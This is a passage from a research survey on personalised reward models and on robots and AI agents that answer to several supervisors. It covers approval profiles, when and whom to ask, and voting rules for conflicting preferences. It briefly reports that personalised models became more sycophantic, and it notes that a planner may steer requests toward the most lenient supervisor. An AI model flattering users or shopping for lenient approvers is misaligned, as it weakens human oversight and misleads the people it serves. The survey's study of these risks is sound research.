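These findings contradict the original results for *LoRe*. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM with only about four training examples per person, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the published code. It stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. In their tests, fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model that the method started from.

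According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with the *LoRe* team indicates that the bug affected the published figures. Its exact effect on the 71.0% is unclear. In a separate test on PRISM, Lee and colleagues measured 60.0% for *LoRe*, 60.1% for a pooled model and 61.8% for their own method.

Other datasets give more encouraging results. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, compared several methods on choices by real people. Their own method uses a first version of each person's reward model to label extra responses, then trains on the labels it is most confident about. The table shows accuracy for people in the training data:

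| Method | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 64.5% | 80.3% |
| Pooled model | 63.2% | 80.3% |
| *LoRe* | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 70.0% | 80.7% |
| *PerSPL* | 70.7% | 83.0% |

The gains over the pooled model on Reddit summaries look large, but the pooled model did slightly worse than the off-the-shelf model, and its accuracy varied a lot between runs. Some of the gains may come from learning shared preferences better. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the personal part from the same fitted model.

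The best way to test personalisation is to ask the people themselves. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model trained on their own earlier ratings to a generic model and to one that received a written description of them. But the model trained on their own ratings was only marginally better than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. A pooled model can adapt to people to some extent, because their questions often reveal what they want. Both trained models also became more sycophantic, so higher ratings may not mean people were better off.

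### Strictness and ranking

The three studies would fit together if people differed more in how strict they are than in how they rank options. Consider two supervisors who score a robot's requests out of 100 and approve those that score at least 50:

| Door | Lenient supervisor | Strict supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Light wooden door | 80 | 60 |
| Heavy wooden door | 60 | 40 |
| Glass door | 40 | 20 |

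The supervisors would agree on every comparison between two doors, so a personal profile would add nothing to a reward model trained on comparisons. But they disagree about whether to approve the heavy wooden door, and a robot that asks for permission needs to account for that.

More comparisons wouldn't reveal the difference. Comparisons depend only on the gap between two scores, so they don't show whether either score is above a fixed threshold, as Xu and colleagues point out. A robot therefore can't learn from them where a person's threshold between approval and refusal lies.

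Raj's results offer the most direct support because they come from PRISM, where Eldagla and colleagues found that personalization did not improve predictions of people's choices. Personal offsets alone reduced the rating error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for personal slopes alone. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because a person's average rating helps predict their other ratings without any information about which response is better.

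Wu and colleagues also found that differences in strictness between people were fairly steady across areas such as travel, health and finance. They calculated how often each person allowed data sharing in each area. For 73.4% of participants, the standard deviation of these rates across areas was below 0.2. The program did poorly for people whose strictness depended on the area. One participant, who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, had a standard deviation of 0.43, and the program correctly predicted only 49.0% of that person's decisions.

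Experts can differ in the same way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated AI responses. One expert gave a higher score than another in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in 15%. The gap between these two averaged 0.55 points on a five-point scale but reached 1.69 points for professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers, a variation that one number per person would miss.

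Some evidence fits the explanation less well. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, Raj's method reduced the error by 9.66% with both offsets and slopes, but either one alone made predictions worse. Differences in strictness may also be small among people with the same training. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that pairs of trained human essay raters differed in average strictness by no more than 1% of the score range, while the study's AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. On one set of essays, the AI judges' average scores were up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although each judge's scores correlated about equally well with the human ones.

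PRISM's offsets may not measure strictness. Two people can be equally satisfied with a response and still give it 60 and 80, because they use the scale differently. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so someone may have a low average because they asked harder questions. An 8.58% reduction in rating error also doesn't measure how many more approvals an agent would predict correctly.

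None of the three studies tested the explanation directly. A test would compare three models of the same people's approvals: a pooled profile, a pooled profile plus one strictness number per person, and a full personal profile. If the second predicted almost as well as the third, strictness would account for most of the benefit of full personal profiles. Wu and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could run this test on data-sharing decisions. Until someone does, it makes sense for a robot to learn each supervisor's strictness first and add more detailed differences only if they improve its predictions.

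### Supervisors with no history

The robot can start a new supervisor's profile with the group's approval rate, as partial pooling does, or with a mix of known supervisor types. Either way, it should treat the first few answers with caution. In Raj's experiment, partial pooling did worse than the pooled model with about three ratings per person, and better from five onward. A scale fitted separately to each person needed 20 ratings to match the pooled model. Partial pooling probably did worse at three ratings because it had to estimate two numbers, a slope and an offset, from very little data.

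Demographic details seem to be a poor substitute for a person's own answers. Without a history of those answers, Wu and colleagues' program did worse than approving everything, even though it had each person's age range, education, gender and attitudes to privacy and AI. Raj compared the personal scales with six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation. Only gender had a statistically significant relationship with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

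New supervisors could instead state their preferences as standing rules, as participants did in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* That study used the rules to control the assistant directly, but an agent could also use them as an initial profile and revise it as answers come in. A rule against opening glass doors would give the robot a preference that it might otherwise need several refusals to learn.

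The robot can keep a separate list of the autonomy levels each supervisor permits and use the list of whoever is on duty. This keeps it from relying on a level that only the most trusting supervisor has allowed. The robot should never treat a group average as permission, so a new supervisor's list would start with the lowest levels, even if every other supervisor allowed the robot to work unwatched.

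### When a person's answers change

People change their answers as they learn what a system can do, and an agent's mistakes can make them less willing to approve. In Wu and colleagues' study, some requests mistakenly included data that the task didn't need. The proportion of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2% for requests without such mistakes and 25.6% for requests with them. Part of this difference may be because only 5 of the 20 requests contained mistakes, so people had fewer chances to choose that option for them.

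Profiles seem reasonably stable over short periods. When Raj fitted the personal scales to each person's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the scales reduced the error by 7.55%, only slightly less than in the main test. But this test covers only the period when people contributed to PRISM, not months of working with the same system. Kirk and colleagues' participants returned after two years, so outdated preferences may partly explain why personal training helped so little.

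Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work, and Wu and colleagues call them an open problem. Two standard statistical methods might help, but these studies tested neither on supervisors.

One way to track changes in a supervisor's judgments is to give old answers less weight. Suppose a supervisor has approved 10 of 50 requests, then completes training and approves 9 of the next 10. The overall approval rate is still 19/60, or 32%. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the estimate rises to about 66%. But when nothing has changed, this discount makes the estimate less precise. It is never more precise than an estimate based on 19 equally weighted answers, however many the robot has collected.

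Discounting also helps with the problem described earlier, in which a robot stops asking and so never finds out that it should start again. Suppose a supervisor refuses the robot's first 20 requests. With the group figures used above, partial pooling puts the chance of approval at 0.12, so the robot stops asking. If the answers lose 1% of their weight each day, the estimate slowly rises toward the group average. After 78 days it passes the break-even point, and the robot asks again. If the supervisor refuses, the robot waits about ten days before the next request. A designer who found these requests too frequent could choose a slower discount.

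The other remedy is to look for sudden changes. If someone has approved 20% of requests in the past, the chance of three approvals in a row is 0.8%. If that person now approves 90%, the chance is 73%. After three approvals in a row, the robot could discard the old record and start again from the group average. For a person whose approval rate was still 20%, this rule would produce a false alarm about once every 155 requests. Waiting for four approvals would make false alarms rarer but delay the response to a real change.

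The robot should also check whether other supervisors have changed. If many people become more lenient in the same week, the likely cause is an update to the robot or an event they all saw. In that case the group average is out of date too, so resetting one person's profile to it would not help. If only one person changes, the cause is more likely training or experience.

Not every change in a person's answers should alter their profile. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* monitored agents more or less closely depending on risk, trust, time pressure and fatigue. An agent that adapted within minutes could mistake a tired supervisor's careless approvals for growing trust. To avoid this, the agent could record the time of day and the number of recent requests, and compare the new answers with the same person's answers early in the next shift. It should be especially slow to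 take on more autonomy because of additional approvals, but it can act on new refusals immediately, since following them is usually safer.

### What a profile reveals

Profiles can contain sensitive information, and a system that uses them to limit the spread of personal data would itself have to collect a good deal of it. Wu and colleagues' program used each person's demographic details and attitudes, along with a record of which data each tool had requested, for what task, and how the person had responded. The tools in the study included a pregnancy app, a dating app and a tax service. Even a record of someone refusing to share data with such a tool can reveal that they use it.

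At work, a profile can also reveal how careful an employee is. A manager might use the robot's records to judge which employees refuse too many requests, and employees who knew this might approve more than they otherwise would. Their profiles would then describe how they respond to being monitored instead of how they judge the robot.

Simple profiles reduce the risk. Raj's method needs only a slope and an offset for each person after fitting. For approval rates, a robot can store counts of approvals and refusals for each kind of door, and reduce both counts slightly every day to give old answers less weight. Partial pooling adds only the group's average and variances. But a robot that deletes the individual records can't search them later for a missing feature, such as whether the door was made of glass.

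People also care how an agent learns about them. Kirk and colleagues found that participants preferred methods that asked them to state or demonstrate their preferences over methods that inferred those preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Supervisors could also inspect and correct a profile built from their own statements. For example, someone who saw an estimated approval rate of 43% for glass doors might tell the robot not to ask about them.

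## Choosing whom to ask and how much autonomy to use

A profile predicts how a particular person will respond. A robot with several supervisors also has to decide whom to involve, what to ask, and whether their help is worth the interruption. The right choice can change within an hour, because people tire, take on other work or lose their connection to the robot. Robotics researchers call these conditions operator states. A robot can detect some of them directly, such as whether someone is on another call, but must infer others, such as tiredness.

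### When skill and fatigue are hidden

*Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that choose, at every step, which operator, a person or a program, controls a robot. Each operator has one or more possible performance profiles, such as alert and tired, and each profile has its own probabilities of success. The system can't observe which profile applies, so it assigns a probability to each one and updates these by Bayes' rule after seeing what the operator achieves. It doesn't need a camera or other sensor to monitor the operator.

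In the main example, a drone has to take a good photo at each of four locations. An alert person succeeds in 90% of attempts, a tired person in 30%, and the drone's software in 60%. If the system considers only the next photo, it should give the person control when the chance that the person is alert is above 50%, because at 50% the person's expected success rate equals the software's (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6).

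Suppose that half of all people are tired after seven tasks, and that an alert person is equally likely to tire at each task. The probability of tiring is then 1 − (1/2)^(1/7), or 9.4%, per task. The table follows someone who is certainly alert at the start and stays in control:

| Photos so far | Chance that the person is alert | Chance that the next photo is good |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 90% |
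| one, good or bad | 0.91 | 84% |
| then a bad one | 0.52 | 61% |
| then another bad one | 0.12 | 37% |

The first photo adds no information because the system is already certain that the person is alert. After the next bad photo, the person is still a slightly better choice than the software, but after another bad one, the software should take over.

Costen and colleagues compared their system with a planner that assumes everyone tires after a fixed number of tasks. Their system used less fuel on average over 2,000 simulations. The gap was much wider when both planners expected people to last seven tasks but the simulated people tired sooner. The fixed-schedule planner kept giving control to tired people, while Costen and colleagues' system responded to the bad photos.

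They also tested changes in skill, using the computer game Angry Birds, in which players catapult birds at pigs. Two programs stood in for human players. One had won the game's AI competition twice, and the other aimed at random pigs and ignored obstacles. The system didn't know which was playing, and after each shot it could give the next shot to a third program. Tracking the player's skill led to more hits when strong and weak players were both common. It made little difference when nearly all players were of one kind, since there was then little to learn about a player's skill. A version that wrongly assumed an even mix did about as well as one that knew the true mix.

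Each experiment used one simulated human and no real people. The system also started with accurate performance profiles, which for Angry Birds came from 150 recorded games by each program, but a new supervisor has no such record.

Another difficulty is that the system learns about operators only while they are in control. This did no harm in the drone simulation, where tired operators never recovered. Real people do recover, and the model allows for this with separate probabilities for resting operators. The estimated chance that someone is alert can then rise during a break until the system tries that person again.

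### Planning around each operator's state

This approach decides only who has control. The system can't ask a person to approve an action, and it doesn't account for the burden on that person's time. The contextual competence-aware system of Mahmud and colleagues can ask for approval and does account for this burden. It extends the single-supervisor model by adding operator states to the robot's description of its situation. These states cover each operator's condition, such as busy or tired, and shared circumstances, such as the weather or other robots' demand for help. The feedback profile, the burden of helping and the likely results of human control all depend on these states.

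The plan also includes the probability that operators' states will change, which may depend on what the robot does. For example, a robot that approaches a hazard may trigger an alert that regains an operator's attention.

This changes the route in their earlier icy-ground example, where only the expert can cross the ice safely. The destination across the ice is worth 100. A robot with a pooled profile always goes to the other destination, which is worth 10. The contextual system goes there only when the apprentice is on duty. When the expert is on duty, it drives to the ice by itself, hands over control and earns 100. If each is on duty half the time, it averages 55, before subtracting the penalty for using help.

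Costen and colleagues' approach would also reach the better destination with the expert, but would use more of the expert's time. It plans each operator's route separately, and the robot's own route leads to the lesser destination, so the expert has to take over where the routes divide, before the ice begins.

A model of how operators' states change can also help a robot decide whether to wait. Suppose the expert is busy and each minute of delay reduces the robot's reward by 5. The better destination gives 90 more reward than the other, so waiting is worthwhile if the expert is likely to be free within 18 minutes.

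Mahmud and colleagues tested their system on a version of the drone mission. The drone could take photos itself, ask the operator to take them, or ask the operator to check them. The operator supported several drones and could be available, partly available or busy. A partly available operator could check photos as usual, but having that person take one cost more. The table shows average results when each planner already knew how the operator behaved:

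| Method | Reward from the mission | Cost of human help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does everything | 263 | 241 | 22 |
| Costen and colleagues' approach, with operator states visible | 286 | 178 | 107 |
| The same, counting the cost of help | 228 | 52 | 175 |
| Single-supervisor system | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Contextual system | 213 | 24 | 188 |

The contextual system scored lower on the mission itself than the single-supervisor system, and scored higher overall only because it used much less human time, which the simulation penalized. If that penalty were less than about 40% as large and both systems behaved the same way, the single-supervisor system would score higher overall, although both would plan differently under a smaller penalty.

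Most of the improvement also seems to come from observing the operator's state and accounting for the burden of help. Costen and colleagues' approach reached 175 points with both, and planning the route and the level of autonomy together added the last 13.

In separate runs, the systems had to learn how the operator behaved. The contextual system reached 100% level-optimality, and the single-supervisor system reached 78%. The single-supervisor system's reward stopped improving after about 500 missions because it was averaging over states that required different levels of autonomy.

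The other test involved a delivery vehicle with two remote operators. One had a stable connection but was sometimes busy helping other vehicles. The other was always available but gave consistent answers only 80% of the time, or 70% when the connection was poor. The contextual system had the lowest average cost on all eight routes. Compared with the single-supervisor system, it reduced the average cost by between 1% and 19% per route, and by 12% over all eight.

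When the time of day and the weather stayed constant, the single-supervisor system also learned to use the right level of autonomy, though more slowly. Its level-optimality fell as low as 70% when they varied. It also requested help from the operators about twice as often as the contextual system.

All these operators were simulated, and the system always had access to their states. This is realistic for a connection or a busy line, but much less so for fatigue. Mahmud and colleagues leave hidden states to future work, and a natural solution would be to estimate them as Costen and colleagues do. The extra detail also takes more data to learn. Two operators with three possible states each, combined with four combinations of weather and demand, give every situation 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 versions. Because refusals add to the expected cost, a planner of this kind may also direct its requests to whoever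 is most lenient.

### When an answer is worth its cost

Basich and colleagues use a quantity called the expected value of sample information to define when a system has learned enough about its supervisor. It measures how much the next response is likely to improve the system's choice of autonomy level. Once this value is close to zero, more feedback is unlikely to change what the system does. They use it to prove that learning settles down, but the same idea can help a robot decide whether to ask a question, and whom:

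value of an answer = lowest expected cost without it − average lowest expected cost with it.

The robot should ask if this value is greater than the cost of asking. An answer that couldn't change the robot's choice has zero value, however accurate it is.

Suppose a robot is allowed to open any door it judges safe. With the earlier costs (1 for opening a door, 10 for leaving it to a person and 60 for damage), it should open a door only when the chance of damage is below 15%. Half the doors are good, meaning the robot wouldn't damage them. Asking a nearby colleague, who can tell good doors from bad ones 80% of the time, costs 0.5 per question. A technician is always right but costs 4.

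| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nobody and leave the door to a person | 10 | 10 |
| Ask only the colleague | 0.5 + 10 | 10.5 |
| Ask only the technician | 4 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Ask the colleague, then the technician if the colleague says "good" | 0.5 + 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 10 | 8.9 |

The colleague's answer alone doesn't change what the robot should do, because even after a "good" there is still a 20% chance of damage, and the robot should leave the door to a person. But the answer helps the robot decide whether to call the technician. After a "good", the technician will probably agree, so calling lowers the expected cost from 10 to 4 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. After a "bad", calling would raise it to 12.2.

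The best plan therefore starts by asking the cheaper, less reliable person. A robot that considered only one question at a time would call the technician first.

The best follow-up depends on how common good doors are. If 80% are good, the robot should still ask the colleague first, but then open the door after a "good" and call the technician only after a "bad". This costs 6.6 on average, compared with 6.8 for calling the technician every time.

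### Planning when to ask

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that plans several steps ahead. At each step, the agent either acts or asks one of several teachers to compare two outcomes. Acting earns a reward that the agent can't see, so it can learn what outcomes are worth only from the teachers. Asking reduces the agent's total reward by an amount that may differ between teachers. The agent assigns a probability to each possible set of values for the outcomes, simulates many sequences of actions and questions, and takes the step with the highest expected total reward.

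In one test, an agent recommended conferences to a student who wanted relevant research papers. Each conference offered a different mix of papers on applications, benchmarks and theory. Each day, the agent could either recommend a conference or ask one of three professors which of two kinds of paper was more relevant. One professor answered at random, one was only slightly better, and one was almost always right.

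The agent that chose both when and whom to ask learned the most accurate values and earned the most reward, with earlier rewards weighted more heavily. An agent that chose when to ask but got a random professor each time usually failed to identify the best conference.

Freedman and colleagues also compared their method with agents that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of planning, because the researchers set the simpler agents to rely on the middle professor, who would choose a paper worth 8 over one worth 1 only 52% of the time.

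In another experiment, the "teachers" were medical tests in a simulated vaccine trial. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a more accurate laboratory test $62. The active method identified the best vaccine with few expensive tests. But an agent that chose vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more over the 1,000 steps, although it never learned which vaccine worked best. Testing is worth its cost only if the benefits come within the period the agent plans for, and here many of them would have come after the trial ended.

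When Freedman and colleagues raised the professors' fees, the agent asked less often and took longer to find the best conference, but its total reward fell only slightly. They warn that biased estimates of reliability could lead an agent to neglect some groups of teachers. Their method assumes that all teachers want the same outcome. If Cleo objects to scratches that others accept, the agent needs to ask her rather than a cheaper colleague.

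### When mistakes are informative

The conference example also shows why an agent may need to know how much better one option is than another. Suppose application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. A conference with 80% application and 20% theory papers has an average value of 6.6, while one with 20% application and 80% benchmark papers averages 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so a teacher who never makes mistakes would give the same answers.

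The share of mistakes a less accurate teacher makes can reveal how much two options differ in value, because under the standard formula mistakes are more common when the options are closer in value.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) built a selection rule on this idea. For each question, the agent chooses the teacher whose answer it expects to leave the least error in its estimates. They tested the rule with 21 simulated teachers who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered to vegans. Across 100 questions, it did better than choosing teachers at random or always asking the most accurate one. The agent first asked accurate teachers, whose answers showed which restaurants were better, and later asked less accurate ones to learn how much better those restaurants were.

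*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) proves that the most accurate annotator isn't always the most informative. In their formula, the information from one answer about a given pair is proportional to β²P(1 − P). Here β is the annotator's noise parameter, which is higher for more accurate people, and P is the probability that the annotator chooses the better output. For a pair whose scores differ by 1 point, this gives:

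| β | Chance of choosing the better output | β²P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The peak is at about 92%, whatever the gap between the outputs. Close calls are therefore best left to very accurate annotators, while obvious cases can go to less accurate ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers who need feedback on legal questions should sometimes ask people other than lawyers. Their proof supports this only if the other people apply the same standard as the lawyers and differ only in making more mistakes. The benefit disappears if the mistakes don't depend on how much better one option is than the other, as with accidental clicks.

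Accuracy matters more than information about the size of a gap when a robot only needs to know whether a door is safe. Information about the gap's size is useful when the robot has to weigh several things against each other, such as speed and scratches.

### Choosing the question as well

Liu and colleagues' method chooses the pair of outputs and the annotator together:

1. The agent estimates the reward function from the answers it already has.
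2. For every available pair and annotator, it calculates how much an answer would reduce the overall uncertainty in the estimate.
3. It asks the annotator from the best combination to compare that pair, then updates the estimate and repeats the process.

The method also lets β vary by topic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many methods for choosing annotators don't.

In simulations with 20 annotators and 1,000 answers, choosing which pairs to ask about reduced the average error more than choosing which annotators to ask. The average error was 3.30 when both were random, 2.16 when the method chose only the annotators, 1.48 when it chose only the pairs, and 1.25 when it chose both.

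The results were different on PRISM, the dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. The researchers sorted annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, then trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons. To save computing time, the method chose the comparisons in batches of 50 or 100. Each model picked the best of two to four existing responses to a question. The table shows the average human rating of each model's picks on a 100-point scale.

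| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the pairs and the annotators gave the best results, but the gain over random choice was only 1.0 point with the smaller batches and 0.5 with the larger ones. Choosing only the pairs was worse than choosing at random. A planner with a good model of its annotators can gain a lot in a simulation, but much of that gain may disappear with real preferences, which don't follow the simulation's formula as closely.

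Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, focus on choosing which questions to ask. Their agent learns from rewards in its environment and from trainers who label its actions right or wrong. After each attempt at a task, the trainers label only the actions the agent is least sure about. If there are N possible actions, the agent is least sure about an action when its probability of being the best is 1/N. The agent also estimates each trainer's reliability as it learns.

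They simulated four trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. In one set of tests, the agent controlled insulin doses for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials. The table shows how much of the time patients' blood glucose stayed in the target range during training:

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
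|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

For all three patients, getting feedback at all helped more than choosing the questions well. In simple grid games, choosing the questions well helped most when only a few routes led to success. When many routes worked, it did little better than random selection, probably because the agent was often unsure which of several equally good actions to take.

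Erskine and colleagues reduced the number of questions, but the whole group of trainers still labeled the selected actions. Their agent could reduce the burden further by first asking the trainer whose answer would be most useful for the effort required, and asking others only if it was still unsure.

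## Deciding when supervisors disagree about the same action

Personal profiles are enough when each person can get a different result, as when two people use the same chatbot and each gets the kind of reply they prefer. But a robot that two people share either opens a door or doesn't, and knowing exactly what each person wants doesn't determine whose preference the robot should follow.

The choice of rule changes the robot's competence even when the supervisors' profiles stay the same. Suppose the lenient supervisor from the earlier door example, who approves 90% of requests, and the strict one, who approves 10%, are on duty together and answer independently. If one approval is enough, requests succeed 91% of the time and asking costs 3.8 on average. If both must approve, requests succeed 9% of the time and asking costs 11.2 on average, so the robot should instead leave the door to a person,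 which costs 10.

Some disagreements don't need such a rule. When supervisors disagree about a fact, the agent can weight their answers by reliability. When they are only applying a manager's judgment, which Coyne calls extension, the manager can decide. The hard case is when supervisors understand the situation, want different things, and are each entitled to a say.

### One decision, three answers

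Dora, Ed and Fay share a delivery robot. Under plan A, it takes a shortcut through Fay's office all day. Under plan B, it uses the shortcut only at lunchtime, and under plan C, it always goes around. They score the plans from 0 to 10:

| Plan | Dora | Ed | Fay | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

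Plan A has the highest average. Plan B wins a majority vote against each of the others, because Ed and Fay prefer it to A, and Dora and Ed prefer it to C. Plan C has the best worst case. It is also the only plan left if any supervisor can veto a plan they score below 2, because Fay would veto both A and B.

More accurate scores wouldn't resolve this, since the rules give different results for the same scores. Standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, so it would choose B if people always picked the plan they scored higher. B would win two-thirds of its comparisons, while A would win half and C a third.

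### The case for each rule

The case for averaging is strongest when people's scores are comparable and gains and losses even out over many decisions. Someone with an equal chance of being Dora, Ed or Fay would expect the most from plan A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also gives a formal argument, based on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's preferences satisfy the usual conditions for rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

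But the theorem doesn't supply the weights, and Dora's 10 may not mean the same as Ed's. If we rescale each person's scores so that their least favorite plan gets 0 and their favorite gets 1, B now wins with an average of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for A and 0.33 for C.

A majority vote avoids this problem because it uses only rankings. Two of the three supervisors would object if the robot used plan A when B was available. But if the robot chooses B, Dora loses 5 points so that Ed and Fay can gain 1 each.

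Protecting the person who is worst off makes most sense when the same person would lose every time. The robot takes the same route every day, so under plan A Fay would score 0 every day, and no later decision would make up for it. But the rule can also impose large losses on some people for a very small gain to another. If Fay gave plan C only 1.1, C would still beat B under this rule, even though Dora and Ed would each lose 2 points and Fay would gain only 0.1.

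A veto suits actions that could do lasting damage, because it protects people from serious harm without letting the worst-off person decide everything. Suppose someone proposes plan D, which scores 9, 9 and 2. The worst-case rule still selects C, but nobody can veto D, and its average is 6.7. Vetoes can rule out every plan, however, so the rule needs a default, which gives extra power to whoever likes that default.

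Ranking supervisors by authority settles disagreements without collecting scores, so it works when time is short and doesn't depend on scores being honest or comparable. If one supervisor tells a robot to stop and another tells it to go on, the robot needs an answer within seconds, and a known person should be accountable for the decision afterwards. The main weakness of a ranking is that the highest-ranking person may know less about the situation than a supervisor who is there.

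Dividing responsibilities among the supervisors deals with that weakness. Fay could decide who enters her office, Ed could set the delivery schedule, and a safety officer could decide which doors stay shut. Each question goes to someone who has the relevant knowledge or the most at stake. Fay would rule out plans A and B, whatever Dora's score. Some actions will fall into two areas, such as opening a fire door in Fay's office, so the division also needs an order of precedence.

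Supervisors who share a robot can sensibly divide responsibilities first, allow vetoes for serious or irreversible harm, and vote on whatever remains. Averaging their scores is harder to justify without good reason to think the scores are comparable.

### Two-person confirmation in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so either of them can veto the action.

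The benefit depends on the two people judging "separately". If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%. If the second person follows the first, both will confirm 10%. The act's preamble allows both people to come from the same organization, and one of them may be the system's operator.

Like the act's other oversight duties, this rule won't apply to biometric identification until December 2, 2027. Even then, EU or national lawmakers can waive it if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could be especially serious.

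### Combining preferences when training AI

Developers of language models already combine people's preferences, though often without choosing a rule for doing so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot" in the training objective. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has found about this.

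If everyone prefers one response to another, any standard voting rule will rank the preferred response higher, but a reward model may not. The model calculates all its scores from the same limited set of parameters, and the values that best fit the other comparisons may get this pair wrong. A 2024 proof shows that this can happen with reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, even when they are trained on everyone's complete preferences.

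Majority votes have a different problem, which is that they can go in a circle. If three people rank responses as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Nash learning from human feedback deals with this by training a model to produce a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average. In this example, it would give each response a one-third chance. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the idea to a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

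Halpern and colleagues also compare how much average value each method can lose. As people's choices become less noisy, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average to the average achieved is at least about twice as high for standard reward learning as for Nash learning. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can do much better than Nash learning. Mixing responses is easier to accept in a chatbot that answers millions of questions than in a robot that would, in effect, decide at random what to do about Fay's office.

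Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-case rule to groups. Their method sorts people into groups, fits a reward model for each, and repeatedly trains the language model to improve the result for whichever group is currently worst off. GPT-4 played the annotators and also judged the results. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model, using one pair of groups with opposing tastes:

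| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The 15-point gap for the second group in the last row exaggerates the rule's benefit, because the worst-case method learned from equal groups. The middle row is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is 8 points. On two other pairs of groups, the second group gained only 2 to 3 points in that comparison. With 50 test prompts, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

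Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules using real people's choices. In one dataset, 2,387 annotators had chosen between AI responses. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated how well each rule would serve that person. Maximizing the average, standard preference learning, and following a randomly chosen person all left some people worse off than if the system had picked responses at random.

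One compromise is to maximize the average score across supervisors without letting anyone's score fall below a set floor. In tests, this protected everyone, but the average fell as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from accommodating a small number of people whose preferences greatly lowered everyone else's scores. The calculations assume that a weighted sum of a few features describes each person's preferences, so a floor protects people only as far as those features capture what they care about.

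### AI agents with several users

Many AI agents now work for teams whose members can give conflicting instructions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well agents handle this. They first released the study in April 2026 and have since extended it to 26 models. Each simulated user had an authority level from 1 to 10. Chief executives had 9 or 10, managers 6, senior staff 4, junior staff 2 and interns 1. They prompted the agent to satisfy every instruction if possible, and to follow the user with higher authority if two conflicted.

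In one test, the agent only had to choose which requests to accept, and the score counted both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused requests. In another test, it had to carry out the instructions, and a program checked details such as the length of a report. The instructions were compatible in 187 scenarios and conflicted in 368.

| Model | Choosing requests | Execution, compatible | Execution, conflicting |
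|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 69.5 | 92.4% | 82.0% |
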